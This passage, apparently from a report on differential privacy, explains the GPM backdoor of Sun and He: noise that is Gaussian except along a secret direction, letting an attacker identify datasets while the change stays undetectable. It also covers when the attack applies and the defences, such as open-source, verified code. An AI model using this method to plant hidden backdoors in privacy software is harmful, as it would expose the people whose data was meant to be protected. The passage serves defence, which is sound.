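These are accidents, but someone could also weaken the noise on purpose. In *GPM*, Sun and He (2025) designed a replacement for the Gaussian noise that a program adds to a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Along one secret direction, the replacement noise falls only in thin, evenly spaced layers, while in all directions at right angles to it, the noise is ordinary Gaussian.

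An attacker who knows the secret direction subtracts the true answers for D from the published list, does the same for D′, and checks which remainder lies in the layers. With suitable settings, this identifies the dataset almost every time. Without the secret direction, no efficient test can tell the altered noise from real Gaussian noise when the list is long enough, assuming certain lattice problems are hard to solve. Testing the program's output therefore cannot rule out such a backdoor.

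The attack requires a published list of noisy values, such as the scores of all the checkpoints or the noisy gradients in DP-SGD. It does not apply directly when the developer publishes only the winner's name, because the noise values stay hidden. Sun and He recommend open-source privacy software, ideally with a formal proof that the code is correct. Gboard's public list of programs allows this kind of inspection, although Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the protected hardware has known security limitations.
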